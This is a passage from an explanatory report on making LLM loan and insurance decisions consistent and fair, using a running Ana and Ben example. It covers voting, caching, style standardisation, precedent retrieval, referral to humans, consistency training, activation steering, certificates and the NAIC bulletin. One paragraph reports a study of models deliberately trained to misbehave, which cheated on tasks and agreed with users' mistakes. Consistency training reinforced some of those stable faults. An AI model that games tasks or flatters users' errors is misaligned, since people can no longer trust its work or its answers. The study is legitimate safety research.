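Setting the temperature to zero also doesn't make the treatment of two people more equal. If wording gives Ana a 0.55 chance of approval and Ben a 0.45 chance, the system will always approve her and always decline him. In a travel experiment in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), researchers varied the traveller described in the prompt. The models named an average of 17.6 destinations at temperature zero and 17.8 at 0.2, so removing the randomness barely changed the effect of the description.

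A lender can also store each decision and return it whenever the same text arrives again. This takes few resources and saves a call to the model. However, an applicant who is rejected by chance the first time will be rejected every time they submit the same text. Storing decisions also doesn't help Ben if he rewords his letter, because the new text won't match the stored text.

Semantic caching converts each text into an embedding and reuses an old answer if a new text is close enough to an earlier one, even if the wording differs (*MemBoost*, 2026). A false match could give Ana's approval to Carla, who copied Ana's letter but had missed nine payments. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) tested caches on 10,000 prompts that all needed different answers. An exact-match cache never reused an answer, and every answer that one similarity-based cache reused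 was wrong. Loan decisions have only a few possible answers, so a false match would sometimes give the right one by luck. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026) describes newer caches that let the operator set a maximum error rate, but an overall limit doesn't control which applicants get the wrong answers.

### Majority votes

In majority voting, the lender runs a file an odd number of times with sampling turned on and takes the most common answer. At temperature zero the votes would nearly always be the same, so extra runs would add little. If each run is independent and has a chance p of approval, the chance that n votes produce an approval is

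P_n(p) = Σ_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^{n−k}

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If Ana and Ben both have a 0.70 chance on each run, five votes give

P₅(0.70) = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

The three terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five approvals. Without voting, the two identical files get different answers 42% of the time. With five votes each, this falls to 2 × 0.837 × 0.163, or about 27%.

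However, if wording gives Ana a 0.55 chance and Ben a 0.45 chance, voting widens the gap between them. Five votes raise Ana's chance to 0.593 and lower Ben's to 0.407, so the gap grows from 0.10 to about 0.19.

| Votes per file | Disagreement when both chances are 0.70 | Ana's chance, starting at 0.55 | Ben's chance, starting at 0.45 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 34% | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
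| 5 | 27% | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| 25 | 3% | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| 101 | under 0.1% | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.69 |

Liu (2026) explains in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* that more votes push any chance above one half towards 1 and any chance below one half towards 0. With enough votes, the gap between Ana's and Ben's chances approaches 1, the same result as choosing the likelier answer at temperature zero. Voting removes the random variation that was partly hiding the effect of their wording.

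Voting also helps least where decisions are least stable. If a file has a 0.55 chance of approval, two separate five-vote decisions still disagree 48% of the time, compared with 49.5% for two single runs. At 0.50, adding votes doesn't help at all. Cooper and colleagues similarly point out that combining retrained models can't settle a case on which the models split evenly.

A stable decision can still be wrong, because repeated runs may share the same mistake. If a model gets the same 80% of files right and the rest wrong on every run, voting leaves its accuracy at 80%. Liu offers a way to check whether voting would help. The lender runs each of a set of files with known answers twice, then counts how often exactly one run is right and how often both are wrong. Voting over three runs is certain to improve accuracy if files with exactly one right run are more than twice as common as files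 with two wrong runs. With 1,000 files, counts of 140 and 60 would meet this condition, apart from sampling error. For loans, the right answer is often unknown, because a lender rarely learns whether someone it declined would have repaid.

Reported accuracy gains from majority voting vary. In *Rating Roulette*, the majority vote of three runs was more accurate than the average single run. But in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), which tested models that work through several steps, voting over three runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points. A wrong early step often led every run to the same wrong answer.

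Five votes cost about five times as much as one, but they needn't take longer if the runs happen at the same time, as they do in a medical billing system described in *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (2025). The system takes the most common value for each part of the result. When two values tie, it chooses the first in a sorted list, which is the lower one in the paper's example. A lender with more than two possible outcomes would need to choose its tie-breaking rule carefully, since always choosing the lower loan offer would disadvantage borderline applicants.

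A lender might put several applications in one prompt to save money. *Judged in Company* (2026) found that when a prompt contains several items, a model's verdict on each depends on the others. Ben's result could change because of who else applied that day.

Voting across different versions of the instructions reduces another source of variation. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini's agreement on a set of labelling tasks rose from 0.71 with one prompt to 0.95 with a vote over ten, though this doesn't necessarily make the labels more correct. Voting also leaves Ben's letter unchanged, so it can't remove a disadvantage that appears under every version of the instructions.

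### Averaged probabilities

If the system returns probabilities, the lender can average them over several runs and apply a cutoff to the result. Unlike a majority vote, the average reflects how far each probability is from the cutoff. Suppose three runs of Ben's file give approval probabilities of 0.95, 0.45 and 0.45, and the cutoff is 0.50. Ben would be declined by a vote of two to one, but he would be approved under averaging because the average is about 0.62.

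The lender has to add up the probabilities of different spellings of the same answer. If a model gives 0.40 to "Approve", 0.15 to "approve", 0.30 to "decline" and 0.15 to everything else, the total probability of approval is 0.55. In an experiment on whether something counted as "covered", *Prompting from the bench* (2025) added up the spellings in this way and then subtracted the probability of "not covered", because a low probability for one answer didn't imply a high probability for the other.

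Averaging makes scores smoother, but two versions of a file can still fall on opposite sides of a cutoff. Priest averaged Jev's payment probabilities over all six orders of the permitted outcomes and set the cutoff to keep the share of complaints receiving money the same. Two style versions of a complaint then received different payment decisions 3.2% of the time, versus 3.3% with a single order. Priest also found no evidence that averaging reduced group gaps more than voting with the same number of runs.

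### One standard writing style

If writing style affects decisions, a lender could have a model rewrite every letter in the same style before deciding. Ana's and Ben's letters would both become something like "I missed one card payment in March 2025 because I was in hospital for three weeks. I paid it in full the next month."

Priest tested this on complaints, fixing his hypotheses and analysis before creating the texts. He took 500 complaints, each written in 36 styles, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite all 18,000 versions in plain, polite English with events in chronological order. GPT-4o-mini and Jev then decided the rewritten complaints. In another arm, he rewrote each version in three styles (plain, formal and simple) and averaged the three results. Decisions are scored from 0 (no action) to 2 (a payment), and a positive gap below means that older, college-educated or higher-status styles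 got better results.

| Measure | As written | One standard style | Three styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, education gap | 0.031 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| GPT-4o-mini, status gap | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| Jev, age gap | 0.015 | −0.012 | about 0 |
| Jev, education gap | 0.008 | −0.007 | about 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, average difference between versions | 0.147 | 0.138 | 0.120 |
| Jev, average difference between versions | 0.084 | 0.085 | 0.068 |

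One standard style reduced GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its status gap by 87%. The gaps in actual payment rates shrank less, from 0.63 to 0.14 percentage points for education and from 0.80 to 0.42 for status. A later repeat on 100 complaints was too small to confirm the reductions. For Jev, the standard style reversed the age and education gaps, putting the groups that had previously done slightly better at a disadvantage.

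Individual decisions did not become detectably more stable, probably because rewriting a letter creates another wording rather than one shared text. Only 799 of the 55,800 standardised texts in the trial were word-for-word identical to another. The rewriting also kept some of the original vocabulary, so Ben's standardised letter might still contain traces of his style.

Using three styles reduced the average difference between versions by 18% for GPT-4o-mini and 19% for Jev. Averaging any three results would produce some of that reduction. When Priest took a majority vote across the three styles, disagreement about payments fell only from 4.1% to 3.6% for GPT-4o-mini and from 2.3% to 1.9% for Jev.

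The method takes little computation, since one standardising rewrite adds a model call about as large as the decision itself. It also kept the systems' sensitivity to important facts within a few percent of its original level. But at least one of two checking models flagged a material factual change in 6.5% of the standardised texts. The rewriting also made complaints less emotional, which could hide signs of distress that some regulators expect firms to notice. Priest recommends using the standardised text only for the automated decision and keeping the original for the record and for human reviewers.

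### Extracting facts and applying a fixed rule

A lender can go further and discard the applicant's wording before making the decision. The language model reads Ben's letter and fills in a form: one missed payment, three weeks in hospital, repaid the following month. Ordinary software then applies a fixed rule to the form. If the model fills in Ana's form the same way, she and Ben must get the same decision.

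Suppose a scorecard gives both applicants 660 points based on their income, rent and employment. It deducts 20 points for each missed payment, unless the applicant was in hospital and repaid within a month, and it approves anyone with at least 650. Ana and Ben both keep their 660 points and are approved. If the model overlooks Ben's hospital stay, the scorecard applies the same rule to a wrong fact, so his score falls to 640 and he is declined.

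*Confidently Wrong* (2026) presents a commercial system of this kind for eligibility decisions. A language model turns written requirements into code, and a separate engine applies it. The engine's decisions fully matched the benchmark's formal rules, as one would expect from software that follows them. This result doesn't show that a model would translate a lender's policy correctly or extract the right facts about Ben.

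Checking the extracted facts against the original text catches many errors but not all. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) applied such checks to rules about who may use computer resources. The checks found 94.6% of the errors that the researchers had inserted, but 77% (24 of 31) of those that arose during real extraction. They sent 10.2% of sentences to a person for review. A lender that tested its checks only on inserted errors could therefore overestimate how well they work.

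Some mistakes are hard to catch because each value does appear in the document. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), a model checked a table of information taken from research papers. It did not detect when the researchers swapped two columns or two rows, and it cited page numbers as support for the misplaced entries. The equivalent error for Ben would be recording his $1,300 rent as his income. Simple checks, such as comparing the extracted income with his bank statement, could catch some of these mistakes.

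Some evidence suggests that focusing on facts limits the influence of irrelevant details. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a system that checks whether debt-collection cases meet legal requirements and supports its findings with quotations from the case files. The researchers replaced the defendants' names in 155 cases with names that signalled different races and sexes. The system's accuracy differed by no more than 0.76 percentage points between groups. The researchers suggest that the factual questions and quotations reduced the opportunity for bias, but they didn't test other signals, such as addresses.

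The extracted form also leaves out anything that has no field. If Ben missed his payment because he was caring for a sick parent, a form with a field only for the applicant's own hospital stays would omit that explanation. The lender could add an "other" field, but someone would then have to interpret it. With a field such as "Is the explanation credible?", Ben's writing style could again affect the model's answer.

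The rule that turns the extracted fields into a decision matters as much as the extraction, because if the lender feeds the fields back into a language model, their format can affect the decision. A conventional scorecard avoids this problem and needn't be less accurate, since a simple formula did well against the models that Azime and colleagues tested.

### Comparing a file with past decisions

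Courts try to decide cases consistently by following precedents, and a lender can do something similar. Software finds the past applications most like Ben's and adds them to the prompt with their outcomes, and the model considers them when deciding his. The lender needs a well-kept archive, and the longer prompt costs more to process.

In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tested the idea by having models judge online comments by a community's standards. The model first marked which of the retrieved cases were good precedents, and the system then based its decision on their outcomes. In four of five groups, this was 20.8 to 32.9 percentage points more accurate than giving the model written guidelines. The gains appeared only when the chosen precedents determined the result. The method suits this task because a community's past judgments are good evidence of its standards, but following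 a lender's past decisions may repeat old mistakes.

In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the recorded outcomes of past cases are wrong. They wrote 65 borderline requests for refunds, warranty repairs and similar benefits under paraphrases of nine real policies. In one, a guest wanted a refund because a rental's hot water ran out after ten minutes. They showed each request to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with three similar cases. Changing only the recorded outcomes of those cases from "deny" to "approve" raised the model's approval rate by 39.1 points.

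Telling the model that past decisions might be wrong reduced this effect to 21.8 points in a separate run. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also followed the recorded outcomes. The researchers detected no such effect in the larger Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol when they chose the similar cases themselves, and with one set of cases Sol moved in the opposite direction.

Removing the outcomes doesn't solve the problem, because the facts of the past cases also affected decisions. When the similar cases deserved approval, six Claude and GPT models approved the new request 13 to 41 percentage points less often than when the similar cases deserved denial. Having only ten minutes of hot water may look like a minor inconvenience next to a rental with none. Ben's application could look weak beside those of people with longer hospital stays.

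Errors in past cases can spread to decisions about new applicants. When Yao and colleagues let a keyword search choose the cases and reversed every recorded outcome, DeepSeek's approval rate shifted by 24.9 points towards the wrong outcomes. Even accurate records reduced Opus's agreement with human judgments by 19.7 points and Sol's by 15.4, compared with showing no cases. The researchers wrote the cases and chose requests that were difficult for DeepSeek, so a lender's real archive might have smaller effects. The search can also cause unequal treatment. If it matches applications by their wording, it could retrieve different precedents for Ana and Ben even if their files contain the same facts.

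### Sending uncertain cases to people

The lender can let the system decide clear cases and send the rest to a loan officer, for example when repeated runs disagree. Cooper and colleagues proposed a similar rule for retrained models. They compute self-consistency, which is one minus the share of pairs of models that disagree, and withhold a decision if it falls below a chosen level, such as 0.75. Applied to ten runs of a loan file, that threshold would let the system decide after a nine-to-one split, where self-consistency is 0.80, but send the file to a loan officer after an eight-to-two split, where it is 0.64. An applicant with a 0.55 chance of approval on each run would be referred about 97% of the time.

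Disagreement can be a useful sign of errors. On Cooper and colleagues' income dataset, the combined models would have been wrong about nearly 40% of the cases they left undecided, but were wrong about only 8% of those they decided. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, answering only when three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of four models, but those models answered only 54% to 62% of the questions. Almost half of the people in Cooper and colleagues' data on criminal reoffending would have fallen below the 0.75 level, so referral can create a great deal of work for staff.

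Some improvements in accuracy come from leaving out difficult cases. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) combined ratings from differently worded prompts. The results matched human scores most closely on all three datasets when the researchers kept only the cases where more than half of the ratings agreed. When they included the remaining cases by using the average rating, the match weakened on every dataset. A lender should therefore measure the accuracy of the whole process, including the decisions its staff make.

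Repeated runs also don't reveal errors that the model makes every time. If the model declines Ben at temperature zero because of his wording, all ten runs will decline him and his case won't reach a loan officer. It would be better to submit several paraphrases of his letter, including one in a style like Ana's, and refer him to a loan officer if the answers differ.

### Why referral can widen group gaps

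Referral helps most when a model is uncertain about the cases it gets wrong. It can therefore widen the accuracy gap between groups if the model is uncertain about its mistakes in one group but confident about them in another. Suppose a lender's system decides 100 applications from each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before referral | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Referred, originally correct | 4 | 20 |
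| Referred, originally wrong | 6 | 10 |
| Correct among those not referred | 86 of 90 (96%) | 40 of 70 (57%) |

The gap in accuracy grows from 30 points to about 38. This could happen if the model had learned to treat informal writing as a sign of poor credit. It would confidently decline many good borrowers who write like Ben, and no loan officer would review those mistakes.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that withholding a model's least certain predictions raised average accuracy on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text, but was less helpful to the group that started with the lowest accuracy. On one language task, withholding half of the predictions raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst group. On celebrity photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell.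 None of the datasets concerned lending, and the models were conventional image and text classifiers.

Referral can also put one group through a slower and less predictable process. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, point out that people from groups with incomplete credit histories may receive more uncertain predictions. They would then wait longer, and their decisions would depend more on which loan officer reviewed their file. Wording could have the same effect. If the lender refers everyone with an approval probability between 0.40 and 0.60, Ana is approved immediately at 0.62, while Ben has to wait for review at 0.55.

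These effects don't appear everywhere. In the New York mortgage data, Cooper and colleagues' method withheld decisions at roughly equal rates for Hispanic and other applicants. They argue that where rates do differ, unequal referral may be better than making more arbitrary decisions about one group. Priest detected no difference between writing styles when he simulated referring the most uncertain 20% of complaints, although his test doesn't rule one out. In its review of earlier work, *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) describes the fairness effects of withholding decisions as mixed.

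The outcome also depends on how well people decide the referred cases. Sargeant and colleagues cite research in which most human overrides of a model either were no better than random or favoured already advantaged groups. They argue that withholding uncertain predictions from staff could amount to indirect discrimination under the UK's Equality Act if the lender can't justify it. They prefer to show staff every prediction, with a warning on uncertain ones, which keeps everyone in the same process. Their analysis uses hypothetical cases, and they acknowledge it is unclear whether such warnings improve decisions.

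Another option is to automate only favourable decisions. Anterior, a company that helps health insurers decide whether to authorise treatment in advance, describes such a system in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026). Its software can recommend only approval or human review. If a lender used a similar system, Ben's wording alone could not get him declined automatically, but it could still make him wait for an answer that Ana received at once.

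## Training and guarantees for similar treatment

A lender that runs its own copy of a model can change the model itself as well as its inputs and outputs. It can train the model to give similar people similar answers, or edit the internal calculations as the model runs. Researchers have also tried to prove that a model meets some version of the Dwork condition, which limits how far two similar people's chances can differ. Much of this work predates current language models or tests them on tasks other than lending.

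### Learning who is similar

Training a model to treat similar people alike usually starts with a similarity metric. Ilvento's method learns one from a human arbiter and is designed to need only a limited number of questions about a sample of people. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) argues that experts can hardly say how similar two people are, but can much more easily judge whether they are equally deserving. It records these judgments as a graph that links people who should get the same treatment. For example, a loan officer could link two applicants without scoring their similarity.

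*An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) inferred a metric from people's judgments about individual defendants' risk of reoffending. Judgments about individuals often exist already, whereas comparisons between people have to be collected for the purpose. A lender could similarly infer a metric from its loan officers' past decisions, although the metric would inherit any bias the officers shared.

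### Training against the worst similar counterpart

*Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020) treats metric learning as the first stage of a process that ends with training a fair model. Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, developed a method for the training stage. For each past case, their software searches for a similar person on whom the model performs worst, then trains the model on that person. The objective is

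min_{θ, λ≥0} { λε + (1/n) Σ_i max_x [ ℓ(x, y_i; θ) − λ · d(x, x_i)² ] }

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers and n for the number of past cases. Person i has the file x_i and the known outcome y_i, such as "repaid". The loss ℓ measures how far the model's prediction for a file is from that outcome. The search looks for the hypothetical file x that maximizes the loss minus λ times its squared distance d from the real file. The average squared distance can be at most ε, and the software adjusts λ to keep the search within that limit.

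Suppose Ana repaid a past loan, and the model gives her file a 0.55 probability of repayment. If the metric ignores wording, the search can rewrite her explanation in Ben's style without adding any distance. If the rewrite lowers the probability to 0.45, a standard loss rises from 0.60 to 0.80. The software then trains the model to predict "repaid" for the version in Ben's style.

Yurochkin and colleagues tested the method on data about 45,000 people, predicting who earned at least $50,000 a year. They swapped "husband" and "wife" and checked whether the prediction stayed the same. It did for 84.8% of people after ordinary training and 93.4% after the new method. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy for high earners and for everyone else, fell from 82.9% to 78.9%. Removing race and gender information before training barely reduced accuracy and made predictions fully consistent when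 race or gender changed. However, swapping "husband" and "wife" left the prediction unchanged for only 86.8% of people, so information closely related to gender still affected predictions.

A second experiment shows that a model can learn to ignore the particular changes used in training without ignoring similar ones. The task was to classify words as positive or negative, and the researchers measured the gap in scores between typically Black and typically white names. Training with a general list of baby names cut the gap from 7.01 to 0.30 and accuracy from 95% to 94%. Training with the test names cut the gap to 0.11, but that model scored a sentence about Italian food 1.11 points differently from one about Mexican food, compared with 0.23 for the model trained with baby names. A lender that trained a model to ignore 36 writing styles would therefore need to test it on others.

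In *SenSeI*, Yurochkin and Sun (2020) used separate terms for accuracy and fairness, training a model h to minimise L(h) + ρR(h). L is the model's average error, and R is the largest average difference in output that the software can produce by replacing people with similar counterparts. A higher ρ puts more weight on similar treatment. R is zero, its best value, even for a model that gives everyone the same answer. They tested the method on income, occupations and toxic comments, but not on lending.

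### Consistency training for language models

Consistency training teaches a language model to give the same answer to equivalent prompts. *Position* (2026), which argues for making self-consistency a training goal, describes adding a consistency term to the ordinary objective. One version is

L(θ) + w · E[ D(p_θ(· | x₁), p_θ(· | x₂)) ]

where x₁ and x₂ are two versions of a prompt, D is the distance between the model's answer probabilities for them, E is an average over pairs and w is the weight of the penalty.

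Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, trained a small model on its own majority answers. They put each question to the model in 4 to 15 formats and, if more than half of the answers agreed, trained it to give that answer in every format. They also moved the probabilities for dissenting or less confident formats towards those for the most confident formats in the majority.

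For Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B, the average disagreement rate between formats fell from 33% to 22% across 11 language datasets. Its average F1 score, an accuracy measure that accounts for false alarms and missed cases, rose from 47.5 to 56.5 out of 100. Nearly all of the improvement came from training on the majority answer. But on a test of whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, agreement rose from 85% to 87% while the F1 score fell from 11.5 to 10.0. The majority answers on that test were unreliable, so greater consistency did not improve accuracy.

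The researchers varied the prompt format, but a lender would use the same format for every applicant, so to help Ben it would have to vary the wording of applicants' letters. If the training versions of Ana's and Ben's letters included both styles, one vote could set the same target for both, which voting over repeated runs can't do. But if the model declined a good borrower on most versions, training would make it decline that borrower more reliably.

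In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) found that consistency training can strengthen a model's faults. They applied seven methods to 108 models deliberately trained to misbehave. The methods generally made the models less likely to cheat on tasks, but more likely to agree with users' mistakes. Depending on the method, this agreement fell in only 12% to 42% of runs. Africa and Mani argue that consistency training tends to weaken faults that come and go as the prompt changes, and may reinforce stable ones. A model's steady preference for polished writing could be a stable fault.

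Ordinary training can also widen differences between groups. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in a person's race or gender. Standard reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers, improved answers overall but widened the gap in quality between groups. The researchers found that their scoring model gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt mentioned a white or male person.

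Demir and colleagues reduced the differences while preserving overall quality. They trained the model to make the average scores of the two sets of answers match, because requiring identical text would have penalised harmless changes, such as "he" to "she". They scored both sets under the same prompt to remove the scoring model's bias. A lender that needs only "approve" or "decline" could compare the probabilities directly, but for a letter explaining the decision, requiring identical text would again penalise harmless changes in wording.

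Consistency training can also work across languages. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) made answers to translated prompts more consistent across 26 languages in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, using a training penalty to keep the model from moving too far from the original. Published tests of consistency training on loan applications or insurance claims are hard to find, so its effect on those decisions is unknown.

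### Similar cases in the same prompt

A lender that can't train its model could show it two similar applications together and ask for consistent decisions. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Metric-Fair Prompting* on 1,273 questions from US medical exams. They used embeddings to pair each question with its nearest neighbour, then told Qwen3-14B that cases with similar decisive facts should receive similar decisions. Accuracy rose from 68% with single questions to 84% with pairs.

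This is only weak evidence for similar treatment, because Wang and colleagues did not measure whether similar questions received more consistent answers. The second question may simply have provided useful clues. The method could also hide a relevant difference. In one output, the model described two patients as differing only in age, although one had had surgery five days earlier and the other two weeks earlier. Both answers were correct, but a similar mistake could affect a loan decision. An embedding might pair Ana with Carla despite Carla's nine missed payments, and the instruction would push the model towards giving them the same decision.

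A question could also appear in several pairs and receive different answers. The researchers had the model review these conflicts and kept the answer with the higher confidence. The experiment did not include lending or insurance.

### Editing a model's calculations on loan applications

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. If a consistent pattern in these numbers corresponds to race, researchers can try to weaken that pattern's influence without retraining the model.

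Cook and Kazinnik tested this on five open models that set mortgage interest rates. They created 197 applicant profiles resembling real applications, with details such as income, loan amount, debts and credit score, and submitted each one both as a Black applicant and as a white applicant. To find the pattern for race, they used pairs of sentences about borrowers that differed only in the word "Black" or "white". They subtracted the models' activations for one version from those for the other and extracted the main direction of difference, known as a control vector.

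In Mistral 7B, race affected activations mainly in the last few layers when the model decided approvals, but also in very early layers when it set interest rates. The names of a historically Black university and a mostly white one produced strong signals along the race direction. Removing the race field from an application would therefore leave the model some information about race.

The researchers then added a multiple of the control vector to the activations for one racial group's applications. They tried different multiples and kept the one that produced the smallest average gap. With race stated in the full application, the results were as follows, where a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.

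| Model | Average gap in rates before and after | Profiles with different rates before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 14.0 → 3.9 basis points | 52 → 19 of 197 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.4 → 9.5 basis points | 31 → 10 of 197 |
| Command R | 23.5 → 12.8 basis points | 64 → 53 of 197 |
| Command R+ | 17.6 → 12.0 basis points | 75 → 55 of 197 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.5 → 6.1 basis points | 24 → 23 of 197 |

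Across all the tests, the average gap fell by about a third, but the number of people treated unequally did not always fall. When Mistral was given only a credit score and a university, the edit cut the average gap from 29.3 to 16.1 basis points, while the number of profiles with different rates rose from 58 to 72.

These results probably overstate what a lender could expect, because Cook and Kazinnik chose the strength of each edit using the same profiles on which they measured its effect. They say the edit did not impair the models' overall performance, but they report no accuracy test, so its effect on accuracy is unknown. The method also requires the lender to know each applicant's race and to process one group's files differently, which could itself be disparate treatment under ECOA. In one simple test, the edit closed the gap by moving white applicants' rates to match Black applicants'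 rates, which were generally higher at low credit scores.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), a study of hiring, reports smaller remaining gaps. Adding realistic details about employers produced racial and gender differences of up to 12% in interview rates. Editing the directions for race and gender typically reduced bias to under 1%, and always to under 2.5%, while largely maintaining performance. Hiring and lending decisions rely on different information, so the study doesn't establish how much accuracy a lender would lose from the edit.

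### Equal decisions with racial information inside

A model can treat groups equally on average while its activations contain racial information that could change its decisions. In the mortgage test by Tripathy and Buckmann, Google's Gemma 3 12B approved applicants with Black and white names at almost the same rate. The average difference between its activations for the two groups grew from near zero to about 1,200 in the second-to-last layer, then fell to about 8 in the last.

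To test whether this difference could affect decisions, the researchers took 32 approved applications with white names and moved their activations towards those for Black names. In layers 18 to 24, the strongest changes turned nearly all the approvals into refusals. The reverse change, made to refused applications with Black names, had much less effect. Differences between names from the same racial group were smaller and changed far fewer decisions, which suggests that the effect was not just a reaction to any change of name.

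The strongest changes were 40 times the average difference between the groups. The experiment therefore shows that the racial information can affect a decision when researchers greatly amplify it, but doesn't show that it determines decisions on ordinary applications. The results also varied between models. In Qwen2.5 14B, changing the activations affected applications with Black names most, while a smaller Llama model stopped producing coherent answers.

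Tripathy and Buckmann did not test removing the information, so their study does not show how doing so would affect fairness or accuracy. They also could not trace the difference to particular features inside Gemma, which suggests that deleting one feature might not be enough. A small amount of further training designed to create bias made Gemma treat the two groups very differently. A lender that retrains a model for another purpose should therefore repeat its fairness tests afterwards.

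Some related methods work on tables instead of text. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran, 2026) edits the activations of TabPFN, a model for tabular data. It also describes earlier work by Dong and Quan, who trained a specialised model on bank fraud and insurance data and reported little loss of performance. Their results on insurance data don't show how a language model would respond to Ben's letter.

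### What a certificate proves

A certificate of individual fairness is a proof that a defined set of changes can alter a model's output by no more than a stated amount. In its strictest form, it shows that

D(Mx, Mx′) ≤ δ for every x′ in S(x)

where x is a person's file, S(x) is the set of permitted changes to it, D is the distance between the resulting outcome distributions and δ is the limit. For a conventional credit model, S(x) might include every file with the same finances and a different recorded sex. The certificate doesn't cover changes outside the set, and it doesn't show that the decisions are correct.

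Many certificates are weaker because they apply to an average. Yurochkin and Sun prove that if their measure R is at most δ, the share of people with a similar counterpart whose output differs by τ or more is at most δ/τ. If δ is 0.01, up to 10% of applicants could still have a similar counterpart whose chance of approval differs by at least 0.10. For a lender with 50,000 applicants, that is up to 5,000 people, possibly including Ben.

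The lender also has to estimate R from a sample. Yurochkin and Sun prove that, with a stated probability, the error in the estimate is below a limit that shrinks as the sample grows. Suppose distances and outputs both run from 0 to 1, and the permitted average distance is 0.1. With 50,000 files, one part of that limit alone is about 2.1, more than the largest possible difference of 1. The actual error may be much smaller, but the lender could not use the theorem to show that.

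Defining S(x) is the hardest part for text. A limit on the number of changed words could include Carla's letter, with its nine missed payments, and exclude Ben's, which keeps every fact. A list of synonyms would avoid some of these errors, but ten words in Ana's letter with two alternatives each would already produce 59,049 versions. Testing them all could prove similar treatment for those versions, but not for a letter with a different sentence structure.

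*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026), a paper on credit decisions, points out that changing only an applicant's recorded race leaves related details, such as postal code, unchanged. It instead compares real applicants from different groups who have similar finances. This avoids implausible files, but the paper does not claim that one applicant's result shows what would have happened to the other if their race had been different.

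Researchers have begun to adapt certificates to language models. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) proposes a framework for formal fairness certificates, and *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) cites training methods that provide provable fairness guarantees for deep models in general. Demir and colleagues describe a statistical approach by Chaudhary and others that gives a high-confidence bound on how often a model responds without bias to a set of related prompts. The bound depends on how the prompts are chosen and on the software used to detect bias in the responses.

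*COFT* (2026) offers a statistical guarantee without retraining the model. The method shifts the model's probabilities for each token towards those it would give if sensitive details were masked. The guarantee holds on average, not for each applicant, and assumes that new cases resemble those used to set up the method. The paper warns against relying on it when the cases change significantly, as they might if a lender entered a new market. Published certificates for language models that decide loan or insurance applications are hard to find.

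## How regulators have approached consistency

None of the main US or EU rules on AI in lending and insurance requires a certificate of individual fairness. Most of what regulators have written is about how firms manage their models, so an examiner is more likely to ask who approved a language model than how often it gives the same applicant different answers.

Regulators' texts mix several demands that have different consequences for the people being assessed. Equal treatment would mean that similar people get the same result, and repeatability would mean that the same person gets the same result if assessed twice. Robustness usually means that a system keeps working when its inputs are faulty or unusual. A duty to keep documents only requires a firm to record what it did, so the firm can comply even if its model is inconsistent.

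### The NAIC's model bulletin

In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. State regulators use bulletins to explain how they interpret existing law, and the model bulletin has effect only in states whose regulators issue it. About half of states had issued it by late 2025. Regulators that issue it expect each insurer to keep a written programme of controls over its AI systems, including those it buys from vendors.

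According to the bulletin, existing insurance law prohibits decisions that are inaccurate, arbitrary, capricious or unfairly discriminatory, whatever tools the insurer uses. That would cover Ben's $78 premium if a random draw produced it. But the bulletin's legal force comes from the underlying statutes, so a regulator would still have to prove a breach of one of them.

The bulletin also lists repeatability among the qualities that insurers might assess in their predictive models, along with robustness, reproducibility and drift. It doesn't say how to measure any of them, and it qualifies the list with "where appropriate". It defines a predictive model as one that mines historic data to predict outcomes, so an insurer could argue that a language model reading Ben's letter isn't a predictive model.

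### The AI Risk Evaluation Supplement

An NAIC working group wrote a set of questionnaires to help state regulators find out what insurers were doing under these programmes. The group first called it the AI Systems Evaluation Tool and later renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*, the new name was meant to reduce confusion about the document, which is not a certification, a rating system or a new law.

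Version 5.0, which the NAIC working group prepared for public comment in September 2026, has four exhibits:

- In Exhibit A, the insurer counts its AI systems in areas such as underwriting and claims, and separately counts the models that directly affect consumers.
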